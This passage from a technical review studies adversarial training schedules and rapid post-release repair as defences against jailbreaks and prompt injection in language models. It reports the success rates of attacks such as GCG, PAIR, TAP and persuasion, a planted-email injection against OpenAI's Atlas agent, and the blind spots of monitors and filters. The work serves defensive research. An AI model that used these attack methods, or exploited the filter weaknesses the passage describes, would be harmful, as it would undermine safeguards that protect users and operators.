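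Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoid calculating the reaction by making the followers' learning part of the leader's environment. The followers query the leader's policy and adapt to it, and the leader's reward depends on what happens afterward, so reinforcement learning can reward the leader for prompting a better response. In a simulated marketplace, a platform trained this way to choose which sellers to display raised average consumer surplus by 8.4% over the best fixed price cap. The method hasn't been shown to work on jailbreaks, where each follower would be a language model that needs its own training run.

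### A fresh attack before every update

When payoffs are opposed, the practical rule is to re-optimise the attacker before every small defender step and then follow the ordinary gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers this way, with the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

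Here $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, $\ell$ the classifier's error and $S$ the set of allowed pixel changes. For each batch of images, the attack starts from a random change and follows the gradient for several steps to increase the error. The classifier then makes one update on the altered images, and the next batch gets new attacks computed against the updated classifier. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the attack took seven steps, so each update needed about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

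The mathematical basis is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions don't strictly hold, because their networks aren't smooth and their attack finds only approximate maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the maxima are approximate, but adds that the method works well in practice, at least against the kind of attack used in training.

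If several attacks are equally good, a step that weakens one can strengthen the others, as happened to the equal-effort defender in the three-family example. Small steps limit the damage: if each step in that example moved 1% of the total effort, and a fresh attacker chose the family each time, the worst-case score would stay within about 0.4 points of the best achievable one.

A fresh attack can still be too weak to train a robust classifier. When Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers on a one-step attack that allowed large pixel changes, the classifiers overfitted to it and had no robustness to the multi-step attack. The CIFAR10 classifier trained on the seven-step attack correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 50.0% under that same attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Both attacks ran on the finished classifier, so they were equally fresh, and the 4.2-point difference comes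 from the 20-step attack being stronger.

Training against strong attacks also made classifiers with too little capacity give every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. A language model that refuses every request would have failed in a similar way.

### How far the last step can mislead

Suppose that moving the defender's weights by one unit changes $L(d, a)$ by at most $K$, whichever attacker it faces. Let $s = \lVert d_T - d_{T-1} \rVert$ be the size of the last defender step. If $a_T$ was a best response to $d_{T-1}$, then for any attacker $a$,

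$$L(d_T, a) \;\le\; L(d_{T-1}, a) + Ks \;\le\; L(d_{T-1}, a_T) + Ks \;\le\; L(d_T, a_T) + 2Ks.$$

The first inequality allows for the change in the defender. The second holds because no attacker beat $d_{T-1}$ more often than $a_T$ did. The third allows for the change in the defender again, this time against $a_T$. Since this is true of the best attacker too,

$$\max_a L(d_T, a) - L(d_T, a_T) \;\le\; 2K\,\lVert d_T - d_{T-1} \rVert.$$

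The measurement gap is therefore at most $2K$ times the size of the last defender step. This is the same bound as for AdvGame's small steps, with $\delta = Ks$ and no earlier gap to add, because the attacker had fully caught up. In the three-family example, a step that moves a tenth of the effort changes any family's success rate by at most 4 points, so the bound is 8 points. The actual gap after such a step from the equal-effort defender is 6 points.

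A small final defender step makes the reported score more accurate, but it doesn't make the model robust. Developers could run the training loop carelessly, fit a new attacker at the end and then take a tiny defender step. The in-loop score would be close to the worst-case score, but both could be very poor. To get a better defender, developers need fresh attackers throughout training.

The bound is also hard to use because $K$ is unknown for language models. If two opening words are almost equally likely, a model that always picks its most likely next word can switch from a refusal to a harmful answer after a tiny change in its weights. Random sampling smooths out such jumps, but $K$ still has to cover every attacker, including untried ones. Tests with known attackers can only give a lower bound on $K$.

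Real attackers also aren't exact best responses. If $a_T$ falls short of the best attacker against $d_{T-1}$ by $\varepsilon$, the bound grows by $\varepsilon$, and developers can discover $\varepsilon$ only by finding a better attacker. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their $\varepsilon$ was small. They restarted their attack from 100,000 random points on each of several images, and nearly all the resulting errors were similar. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't do much better. There is less reason for confidence with text attacks. The attacker against Data Sentinel, for example, failed almost every time until midway through its training.

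Developers also don't know which attackers will come. Balcan and colleagues study a leader who faces several types of follower and has clues about which type is next. They prove that choosing a good strategy can be much easier than predicting the type, because a wrong prediction may do the leader little harm. Defenders may therefore not need to know exactly who is attacking. But the model assumes that the leader knows every type's best response, which developers don't know for jailbreaks.

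### Giving the attacker more steps

The most direct way to approach a best response is to train the attacker for many steps per defender step. Fiez and colleagues give some theoretical support for this. They prove that training converges to a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium when the leader learns more slowly than the follower, with the ratio of its learning rate to the follower's shrinking towards zero. The proof assumes smoothness conditions and a starting point close enough to a suitable solution.

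They also explain why a simpler method has nearly the same effect. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces images and another tries to detect the fakes. An earlier technique, unrolling, gave the detector several updates while the generator stayed fixed. As the number of updates grows, the detector approaches a local best response, and the reaction term approaches zero in a game with opposed payoffs. In the GAN experiments by Fiez and colleagues, including the reaction term stopped the two networks from cycling. However, a local best response may not be the best attack. An attacker that has perfected one style of prompt may meet the theorem's condition even though another style would work much better.

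*Active Attacks* (2025) addresses this problem in language models by resetting the attacker, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that draw toxic answers. From time to time, the developers fine-tune the defender on all the attacks found so far, which makes those attacks less rewarding. They then reset the attacker and its memory of recent attacks, so it has to search again. Resetting should help when an attacker has narrowed to one style, as MAGIC's seems to have done, though each new attacker has to relearn what the last one had learned.

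In *Active Attacks*, each defender update is a whole round of fine-tuning, so the bound above guarantees little after the final round. The method follows the practical rule's long search but not its small defender step. Doing both would take a lot of compute, because a thousand defender steps would need a thousand attacker runs.

Pretrained followers could reduce that work. Gerstgrasser and colleagues train one follower across many leaders, so that it can respond to a new leader after a small set of queries, without retraining. For jailbreaks, the equivalent would be an attacker that reads a sample of the defender's replies and adapts its attacks to them. It would adjust quickly to a new defender, but it might miss weaknesses unlike those of the defenders it had trained against.

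To measure the schedule's effect, researchers need runs that differ only in the attacker's share of the training steps, as when Bullwinkel and colleagues varied AdvGRPO's alternation interval. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains AI agents to resist attacks, instead uses a baseline that keeps the attacker fixed after an initial round of fine-tuning and updates only the defender. This comparison can show whether continuing to train the attacker helps, but not how often to train it.

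### A pool of attacks kept up to date

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, also introduced an early language-model version of the practical rule. Its defence, R2D2, trains against GCG, a gradient-based search for attack text. Generating one GCG prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, so starting from scratch at every training step would have taken too long. Instead, the developers kept a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and improved a few at a time.

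1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run GCG on each for five steps against the current defender.
3. Update the defender once, making the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Ordinary chat data in the same update preserves its usefulness.
4. After every 50 updates, replace a fifth of the pool with new starting prompts.

The run had 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. Building each attack from scratch would have taken about 1,330 processor-hours for the attacks alone. But GCG revises each saved prompt only about once every 22 updates, so the prompt is out of date by then, and five steps may not be enough to bring it fully up to date.

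A fresh attack of the same kind, GCG, nevertheless succeeded only 5.9% of the time against the finished R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version. The R2D2 model resisted every attack in the benchmark better than an otherwise similar model trained without R2D2, but the improvement was smaller against PAIR, TAP and other methods unlike GCG. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a standard model built on the same base.

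Later tests were less favourable. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied R2D2 to four other models and measured success rates of 14.4% to 35.5% for GCG and 12.6% to 41.6% for PAIR. The 5.9% in *HarmBench* therefore doesn't carry over to every defender, though this isn't a failed replication, because the base models and judges differ.

The same tests also include adaptive attacks on MART, whose developers reported none. GCG succeeded 22.4% to 29.3% of the time against the MART defenders, and PAIR 10.2% to 16.6%. On all four models, PAIR succeeded less often against MART than against R2D2, even though MART's attacker lagged by whole rounds of training. This is probably because MART trains on readable prompts, which resemble PAIR's more than GCG's do. Training on attacks similar to those the defender will face may matter more than keeping the attacks up to date.

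### Replaying old attacks

Replay, as in DACE's pool, mixes stored attacks into later updates so that the defender stays robust to them. It takes little extra compute because the attacks already exist and only the defender has to process them again.

Wang and colleagues use a more selective form in Safety Self-Play, or SSP, where one model plays both roles. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a safe refusal or redirection) to 5 (full compliance), which converts to a defender reward $\bar r$ between 0 and 1. Prompts that draw a low reward go into a pool. The system then replays the prompts with the highest priority, where the priority of prompt $i$ is

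$$(1 - \bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}.$$

$N$ is the number of prompts in the pool, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed prompt $i$, and $c$ is a constant. The first part raises the priority of prompts that the defender handles badly, and the second raises the priority of prompts that the system has seldom replayed. With $c = 1$ and 100 stored prompts, a complete failure replayed nine times has a priority of 1.68, while a half-failure never replayed has a priority of 2.65, so the system replays the half-failure first.

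The researchers also trained a version without replay. The figures below are attack success rates against the finished defenders.

| Defender | GCG, no replay | GCG, with replay | PAIR, no replay | PAIR, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Mistral 8B | 9.5% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 6.5% |

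Replay helped in every case, but most of the improvement came from self-play. With no defence, GCG succeeded 85.2% of the time on Qwen. Self-play without replay cut that to 4.7%, and adding replay cut it by another three points. The evidence for the priority formula is weaker. Wang and colleagues describe the full system as consistently the best, but on Mistral the version without the formula did slightly better against GCG, PAIR and TAP. They also report the same Vicuna result as 5.1% in one table and 10.1% in another, so differences of a point or two should be read with caution.

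SSP removes a prompt from the pool once the defender handles it well on replay. This saves effort, but without that prompt in the pool, the defender could reopen the old weakness while fixing another. The attacker would then have to rediscover the old weakness. Keeping a sample of solved prompts in the pool would guard against this with little extra effort.

Replay doesn't remove the optimism from the in-loop score either, because the inequality for a frozen attacker also applies to a pool of old attacks. It probably narrows the gap, though, because a varied pool misses fewer weaknesses.

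### Populations of attackers and defenders

Besides replaying old prompts, developers can keep old attackers and defenders. The simplest version is fictitious play, in which each side plays a best response to the average of the other side's past strategies. In two-player games with opposed payoffs, the players' average strategies over time converge.

The double oracle method chooses the mixture more carefully. Each side keeps a short list of strategies. A solver finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to these lists, which gives each strategy a probability. Each side then finds its best response to the other's mixture and adds it to its list. The process can stop when neither side's new strategy does better than its current mixture. In the three-family example, the defender's list would soon contain one specialist per family, each with a probability of one third.

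Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, follow the same procedure but use reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. Ma, Yang and colleagues applied PSRO to language models in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023). They call the contest the Red Teaming Game and their method GRTS. Attackers and defenders were 3-billion-parameter models that held three-turn dialogues. The first prompt came from a dataset, and the attacker wrote the other two. A toxicity model scored the answers, giving harmful ones positive scores, and attackers also earned a bonus for attacks unlike the existing ones.

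In each iteration, a new attacker and a new defender each train against opponents drawn from the other side's current mixture, then join their own side's population. The researchers measure how every new pairing performs and end the iteration by recalculating the mixtures, not by updating a defender. The newest attacker is already included when the defenders are weighted, so the final defender mixture isn't fitted only to older attackers.

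Over 15 iterations, exploitability (also called the duality gap) fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the toxicity scale. Exploitability is more useful than a low attack success rate because it should be high for a population that has only beaten a weak attacker. But the estimate depends on the responses that training finds, so a better attacker could reveal a larger gap.

Success rates depended strongly on the attacker. By the end, the dataset prompts used in the first turn succeeded about 1% of the time, down from 52%, while the final attackers succeeded about 10% of the time in later turns. The defenders were almost invulnerable to the untrained attacker, so a test with that attacker would have missed most of the remaining risk.

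Ma and colleagues also trained a defender against one fixed attacker. Its average toxicity score was −9.65 against that attacker, which looks very safe, but +7.43 against attackers from the GRTS population, which looks quite unsafe. The population-trained defenders scored −6.90 against an attacker trained on a fixed defender. That attacker hadn't adapted to them, though, so this is a weaker test than the one failed by the defender trained against one attacker.

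The spread of payoffs between pairs of models first grew and then shrank. The researchers read this as a sign of a middle phase in which strategies beat each other in a cycle, with less cycling near equilibrium. This reading fits the idea that a loop with a single attacker and defender can get stuck, but the spread of payoffs is only an indirect measure of cycling.

The compute required grows quickly with the number of iterations. Fifteen iterations need 30 reinforcement learning runs, and each population grows from one model to 16, which makes 256 pairings to measure. This was feasible for 3-billion-parameter models on eight A100s, but a large commercial model would need much more compute. The convergence proof also assumes near-exact best responses and a diversity bonus that fades to zero.

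The result is a mixture of defenders, and releasing it means hosting all of them and choosing one at random for each conversation. Random choice works less well when attackers can retry. Suppose that one of 15 equally likely defenders always fails on some prompt and the others never do. A single attempt succeeds 6.7% of the time, but 15 attempts succeed about 64% of the time and 50 attempts about 97%. The equilibrium guarantee for single conversations gives little information about the share of requests that a persistent attacker could get answered.

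### Averaging strategies and averaging weights

A single averaged model would be much cheaper to host than a mixture. But averaging the strategies of two defenders is a different operation from averaging their weights. In the first case, a random choice decides which defender answers, so the success rate of any attacker is exactly the average of its rates against the two:

$$L\big(\tfrac12 d_1 \oplus \tfrac12 d_2,\; a\big) = \tfrac12 L(d_1, a) + \tfrac12 L(d_2, a),$$

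where $\oplus$ denotes the random choice. The theorems on fictitious play and time averages rely on this equation. In the second case, the developers build one new network whose weights lie halfway between those of $d_1$ and $d_2$. Its success rate can be higher or lower than either of theirs.

Averaging the weights of two networks that behave identically can produce a network that behaves differently. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1. It does the same if both are −1, because the signs cancel. Averaging these two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, and a network with those weights returns zero for every input.

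Averaging weights and averaging strategies give similar results when the networks are close together, because a small change in weights usually has a roughly proportional effect on behaviour. The recent versions in AdvGame's moving average are probably close enough for this to hold, though the average may help more by steadying training than for game-theoretic reasons. A loop that swings between very different defenders has the most to gain from averaging strategies, but averaging weights is least likely to be a good substitute in that case.

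### Which schedules have faced fresh attackers

The evidence for these schedules is uneven. Fresh attackers in the table include those that adapt without retraining.

| Schedule | Evidence | Result against a fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full leader's gradient | Theory, simple games and GANs | None for language models |
| New attack before every small step | Image classifiers | 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack; not a language-model result |
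| Pool of refreshed attacks | R2D2 | GCG: 5.9% in the original test |
| Replay of old attacks | SSP, DACE | SSP: GCG at 1.5% to 8.8%, if the attack ran anew on each defender. DACE: X-Teaming at 79.1% |
| Populations | GRTS | About 10% for attackers from the same training process |
| Averaging of strategies alone | Game theory | None for language models |
| Averaging of weights | AdvGame | PAIR at 7.2% and GCG at 25.3% for the whole method; only fixed prompts for the version without averaging |

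These rates come from different models, attacks and judges, so we can't use them to rank the schedules. Only SSP's replay comparison tests the effect of a single component with attacks that can adapt. For R2D2, no result separates the benefit of refreshing the pool from the benefit of training on GCG prompts at all. A run with the same 180 prompts, frozen after their first optimisation, would separate the two.

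## The view that the defender should keep updating after release

A company that hosts its own model can keep changing it after release, whereas the training schedules in the previous section all end when the developers freeze the weights. If the developers can notice an attack and block it within days, attackers have to find a new one.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed relying on repairs of this kind. They noted that people had publicly broken leading jailbreak defences within hours of release. Training can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but a developer who watches real traffic doesn't need to predict them, because attackers reveal the weaknesses they can exploit. The defender can then remain a follower after release if it responds quickly.

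A hosting company can also respond by updating a separate filter that reads each prompt first, which is much quicker than retraining the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks.

### What each day of delay costs

Suppose someone finds a working attack at time 0. It keeps working until the company detects it, which takes $T_d$ days, and repairs the weakness, which takes another $T_r$ days. If people use the attack successfully $u$ times a day, this first cycle produces $u(T_d + T_r)$ harmful answers. Attackers then look for a variant that gets past the repair. If they find one with probability $q$ after each repair, and every variant takes as long to detect and repair as the original, the expected total is

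$$H = \frac{u\,(T_d + T_r)}{1 - q}.$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 40 times a day, detection takes five days, the repair takes two more, and attackers have a 50% chance of finding a working variant after each repair. Each cycle produces 280 harmful answers, and there are two cycles on average, so the expected total is 560.

| Change to the example | Expected harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 560 |
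| Repair takes one day instead of two | 480 |
| Detection takes two days instead of five | 320 |
| Chance of a working variant falls to 20% | 350 |
| Chance of a working variant rises to 90% | 2,800 |

Suppose a second company trains a more robust model, on which an attack succeeds only eight times a day, but updates it only every 180 days. An attack found just after release produces 1,440 harmful answers before the update. The first company's model produces fewer in total, although it is five times easier to exploit each day. The first company would lose this advantage only if attackers found a working variant after more than about 81% of its repairs.

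The formula assumes that use stays constant, but when an attack spreads online, speed matters much more than the formula implies. If an attack is used once on the first day and its use doubles daily, it produces 127 harmful answers in seven days but only 15 in four.

### Repairing from a single example

Peng and colleagues tested whether a company could repair a weakness after seeing very few attacks. They used six attack families, including PAIR, requests written in code, and conversations that build up over several turns. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a filter that screened incoming prompts.

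For each family, the researchers took a few successful attacks and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones. They used this larger set in five kinds of repair:

- fine-tuning the filter on the attacks and on harmless prompts
- having a language model write text-matching rules
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the filter the most similar known attacks each time it judged a prompt
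- adding protective text to the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning the filter worked best. With one observed example per family, it reduced the success rate of new attacks from the same families by an average of 99.6%. On variants that weren't used in the repair, such as requests in a different code, the reduction was 93.6%. The text-matching rules also did well on the original families but much worse on the variants. Across both test sets, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after fine-tuning without the generated examples and 1.3% of the time after fine-tuning with them.

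However, Peng and colleagues prepared a fixed set of variants in advance, so no attacker could study the repaired filter and try again. The researchers acknowledge that people who learn how the repair works may be able to design attacks around it. A low success rate per attempt also doesn't imply a low $q$, because attackers can keep trying until one variant works.

The fine-tuned filter blocked few additional harmless prompts, but the harmless prompts used in the test came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied harmless examples for the repairs. The filter could block more of ordinary users' harmless prompts in other settings.

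### How often a filter needs repair

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a filter goes out of date. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, then trained a filter on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining the filter every week on its own judgements reduced the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts. In the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly. But when the researchers started with only a week of hand-labelled prompts, monthly retraining was barely better than not retraining, presumably because the filter's early mistakes became training data for later versions.

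These results suggest that even monthly updates can keep up with jailbreaks that spread gradually. They may not hold for determined attackers, because the researchers assumed nobody was adapting to the filter. Most of the jailbreaks also came from a simulation that used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate which ones people would have used each day.

### OpenAI's updates to Atlas

OpenAI repeatedly repairs the agent in its web browser, Atlas, where the main concern is prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that tests draft attacks on a simulated copy of the agent and revises them based on the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

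When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. By late December 2025, one such round had produced a new version of the agent for all Atlas users. In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email made the earlier agent send a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user wanted. The Decoder reported that, according to OpenAI, the updated agent spots the planted instruction and asks the user how to proceed.

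In the timing model, a repair that arrives before outsiders find the attack prevents all the harm from it. But OpenAI gave no attack success rates or repair times, so it's unclear how often this happens. The resignation attack's failure is also weak evidence, because OpenAI had used that attack to strengthen the agent.

Later figures cover OpenAI's models in general, not Atlas. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that a class of injection discovered by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red had finished training, so the 0.05% is close to an in-loop score. GPT-Red can revise a prompt based on the model's reply, but it had never been trained against GPT-5.6 Sol.

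OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives one of the few public repair times. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. These vulnerabilities, combined with an attack that hijacked the agent, formed an exploit that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. But the exploit depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can fix without retraining a model. The one-day figure also leaves out the time before anyone reported the flaws.

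The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI for longer, testing its safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The teams met roughly weekly, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between tests. The institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Towards the end, it could still find attacks that beat the whole system, but developing one triggered many automated warnings, which in normal use would probably have led to a ban. A company may therefore stop some attackers before their first success, a possibility the timing model doesn't account for.

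### Old attacks that work again

Updating a defender can undo an earlier repair. In the three-family example, training against the newest attack reopened the previous weakness each time. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls a similar problem security regression, where an updated detector misses malware that the old version caught. Antivirus companies can avoid it with fixed signatures, which keep catching the same samples but miss slightly altered versions. Jailbreak filters face a similar trade-off between narrow rules that keep working and retrained models that generalise better.

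*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) may be an example. Franco attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The persuasion attack reworded each request once, with no feedback from the target. The figures are shares of attack attempts.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
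|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, child-safety requests only | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a well-known attack that had almost stopped working began to succeed about once in 13 attempts. Over the same update, TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell by almost half. The overall success rate would not show this drop, and a test of child safety alone would miss the rise in the well-known attack's success.

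The comparison is imperfect because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and therefore considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Fable 5.1 also answered more of the prompts (76%, compared with 56% for Fable 5). Among answered prompts, TAP's success rates were fairly close, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, but persuasion's rose from 0.7% to 9.5%. The study shows that an old attack can return after an update, but not that fixing another weakness caused the return, because nothing in it links the rise to a particular repair.

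Updates to Grok also had uneven effects. Using combinations of techniques chosen by experts, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas of harm, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

Regressions aren't inevitable, though. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models were generally harder to jailbreak. The guardrail in *RvB* kept its protection against earlier attacks as it gained rules. By the fourth round, the attacker needed an average of 11.1 turns to get through, up from 1.5, but the guardrail still stopped only 45% of that round's attacks. Developers can also catch some regressions by testing each new version against past attacks, much as replay reuses those attacks during training.

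### When a fast repair isn't enough

Repair after release doesn't protect a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The developers can publish a safer version, but they can't recall existing copies, and anyone who wants harmful answers has a reason to keep the old one. People who run their own copy can also leave out the filter. In the timing model, $T_r$ is infinite for these copies, so the harm continues for as long as people use the attack. The case for training the defender to move first is much stronger for models with downloadable weights.

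A company can't fix even a model it hosts if nobody notices the attack. Victims of prompt injection may complain when an agent sends the wrong email, but someone who deliberately obtains a harmful answer has no reason to report it. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise harmful answers after sending them. They suggest paying people to report jailbreaks. This works best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers.

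Automated monitoring can help with unfamiliar attacks, but it misses many of them. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that takes a prompt that drew a harmful answer, replaces its request with ten others, and checks whether the model answers those too. They tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from their data. The monitor caught 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of successful GCG attacks, while the regularly retrained filter caught 10% and 14%. A company that relied on the filter alone would have missed most of these attacks, and so would not have known what to repair.

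A short delay may still be too long if one answer can cause grave harm. Suppose each harmful answer in the invented example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a disaster. The chance that the 280 answers in a seven-day cycle lead to at least one disaster is then 24%. Cutting the cycle to a day reduces that chance to about 4%, which would still be unacceptable for a disaster such as a biological attack. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases. They consider it better suited to harms that build up slowly, or to misuse that requires a long series of exchanges.

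Finally, each repair creates a defender that no attacker has yet tested. If the company checks only that the reported attack now fails, it has an in-loop score for the new version, which is probably too high. Testing the new version with a fresh attacker takes time, during which the old weakness stays open. In the invented example, an extra day of testing adds 40 harmful answers to each cycle. That day would be worthwhile if the findings helped the company reduce the chance of a working variant from 50% to below 43%.

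## Whether the order of updates or the weakness of the attacker is to blame

When a released defender fails against a new attack, the last training attacker may have been out of date. It may also have been weak or narrow throughout training, in which case the defender never trained on most of the attacks it would face, whatever the order of updates.

If the attacker is stale, the team can retrain it more often, shorten the final defender update, or mix old attacks into training. None of these changes helps if the attacker never finds the attacks that matter. The team then needs a stronger attacker, a reward for varied attacks, or attacks from outside the loop.

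A loop can also have both faults, and then fixing only one may not help at all. The table shows the finished defender's worst-case score in the three-family example without carry-over, when the attacker can write attacks from A and B but never discovers C.

| Defender's training effort | Attacker finds only A and B | Attacker finds A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Final update puts everything into one family | 45% | 45% |
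| Effort spread evenly over the families found | 45% | 31.7% |

Correcting only the schedule lowers A and B to 25% each but leaves C at 45%. Improving only the attacker leaves two families at 45%, because the final update protects against just one. A researcher who tested one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could save the attacker and defender late in a training run, then continue from that point in three ways, giving each side the same number of further steps in every branch. One branch would train the attacker and then the defender, each in a single block. Another would train the defender first, against the saved attacker, and then train the attacker. The third would alternate between them every few steps.

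The researchers would then freeze the finished defenders and test each against the same outside attackers, with the same requests, judge and budget. If the defenders did equally well, the order of updates would have affected only the in-loop score. If the small-step defender did better, long updates against a stale attacker would have harmed the others. Repeating all the branches with a stronger or more varied attacker would fill in the four cells of the table above.

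Holding the attacker's quality constant is the difficult part, because an attacker's skill depends on the defender it trains against. The branches would start with the same attacker but might end with different ones. Researchers could check for this by testing each attacker on models outside the loop and measuring how varied its attacks are.

A simpler version would be to save all the attacks from one finished run and train two new defenders on them, one in the original order and one in random order. Both defenders would see the same attacks equally often, so with enough repeated runs any consistent difference would come from the order. This would show whether ending on the newest attacks makes a defender forget the older ones, but not whether a fresh attacker would have found better attacks.

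No published study appears to have run either version.

### Switching sides every step or every ten steps

The AdvGRPO study by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft includes the closest existing test. AdvGRPO freezes the defender while the attacker trains for ten steps, then freezes the attacker while the defender trains for ten. The researchers compared this with a version that switches sides after every step. At the end of a defender phase, the attacker is ten defender steps out of date in the standard version and one step out of date in the other.

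Each version ran three times with different random seeds. The figures below are the average percentages of prompts that drew a harmful answer, with the standard deviation between runs. The last row is from a separate test in which the attacker had no training before the loop began.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch every ten steps | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
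| Switch every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| Switch every ten steps, untrained attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

If a ten-step lag were harming the defender, switching every step should have helped, but the results were the same or slightly worse. With only three runs, however, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching every step on WildJailbreak ranges from about 13 points better to 15 points worse. With this much variation between runs, researchers would need roughly 23 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, or about seven for a ten-point difference.

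The choice of tests is a bigger problem. All four are fixed attack sets, which can miss the harm that a stale attacker causes, as in the three-family example. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report no adaptive attacks on the finished defenders.

Even the longer lag in this comparison is only ten small steps, so the result is weak evidence about loops like MART, where the attacker falls a whole round of fine-tuning behind. The runs also stopped at 300 steps, although rewards in the main experiment took about 500 steps to settle.

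Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report which side trained last. For their main results, they used the defender from about the point where the attack reward levelled off. They explain that further training would risk overfitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. Changing the order of updates wouldn't address that lack of variety.

### Starting with a stronger attacker

In standard AdvGRPO, the attacker first learns to attack a fixed model, then trains alongside the defender. Without the first stage, average failure rates rose on all four benchmarks. The biggest rise was on WildJailbreak, from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the variation between runs also tripled, so a single bad run could account for much of that increase.

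Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that when both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. The attacker then rarely succeeds, which leaves the defender few failures to learn from but produces an excellent in-loop score.

Increasing the attacker's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters seemed to help too. The defender's failure rate fell from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, though only from 25.7% to 24.0% on DAN. These figures come from one run per attacker. The defender trained against the larger attacker also answered fewer harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (88.8% compared with 95.6%), so some of the improvement may come from extra caution.

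*MAGIC* reports a similar benefit from preparing the attacker. Its defender balanced safety and helpfulness better when the attacker had first learned from example attacks than when the attacker started from the base model. The prepared attacker's prompts were both stronger and more varied, so the comparison can't show which quality mattered.

Removing a model's safety training isn't enough to make it a strong attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested single-prompt attacks on GPT-4.1 with requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The original 14-billion-parameter model succeeded on 23.3% of requests, a version without safety training on 22.5%, and a version trained as an attacker on 79.1%. A team that uses an uncensored model as the attacker without training it to attack could therefore be training its defender against a weak opponent in every round.

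### Strong attackers can still be narrow

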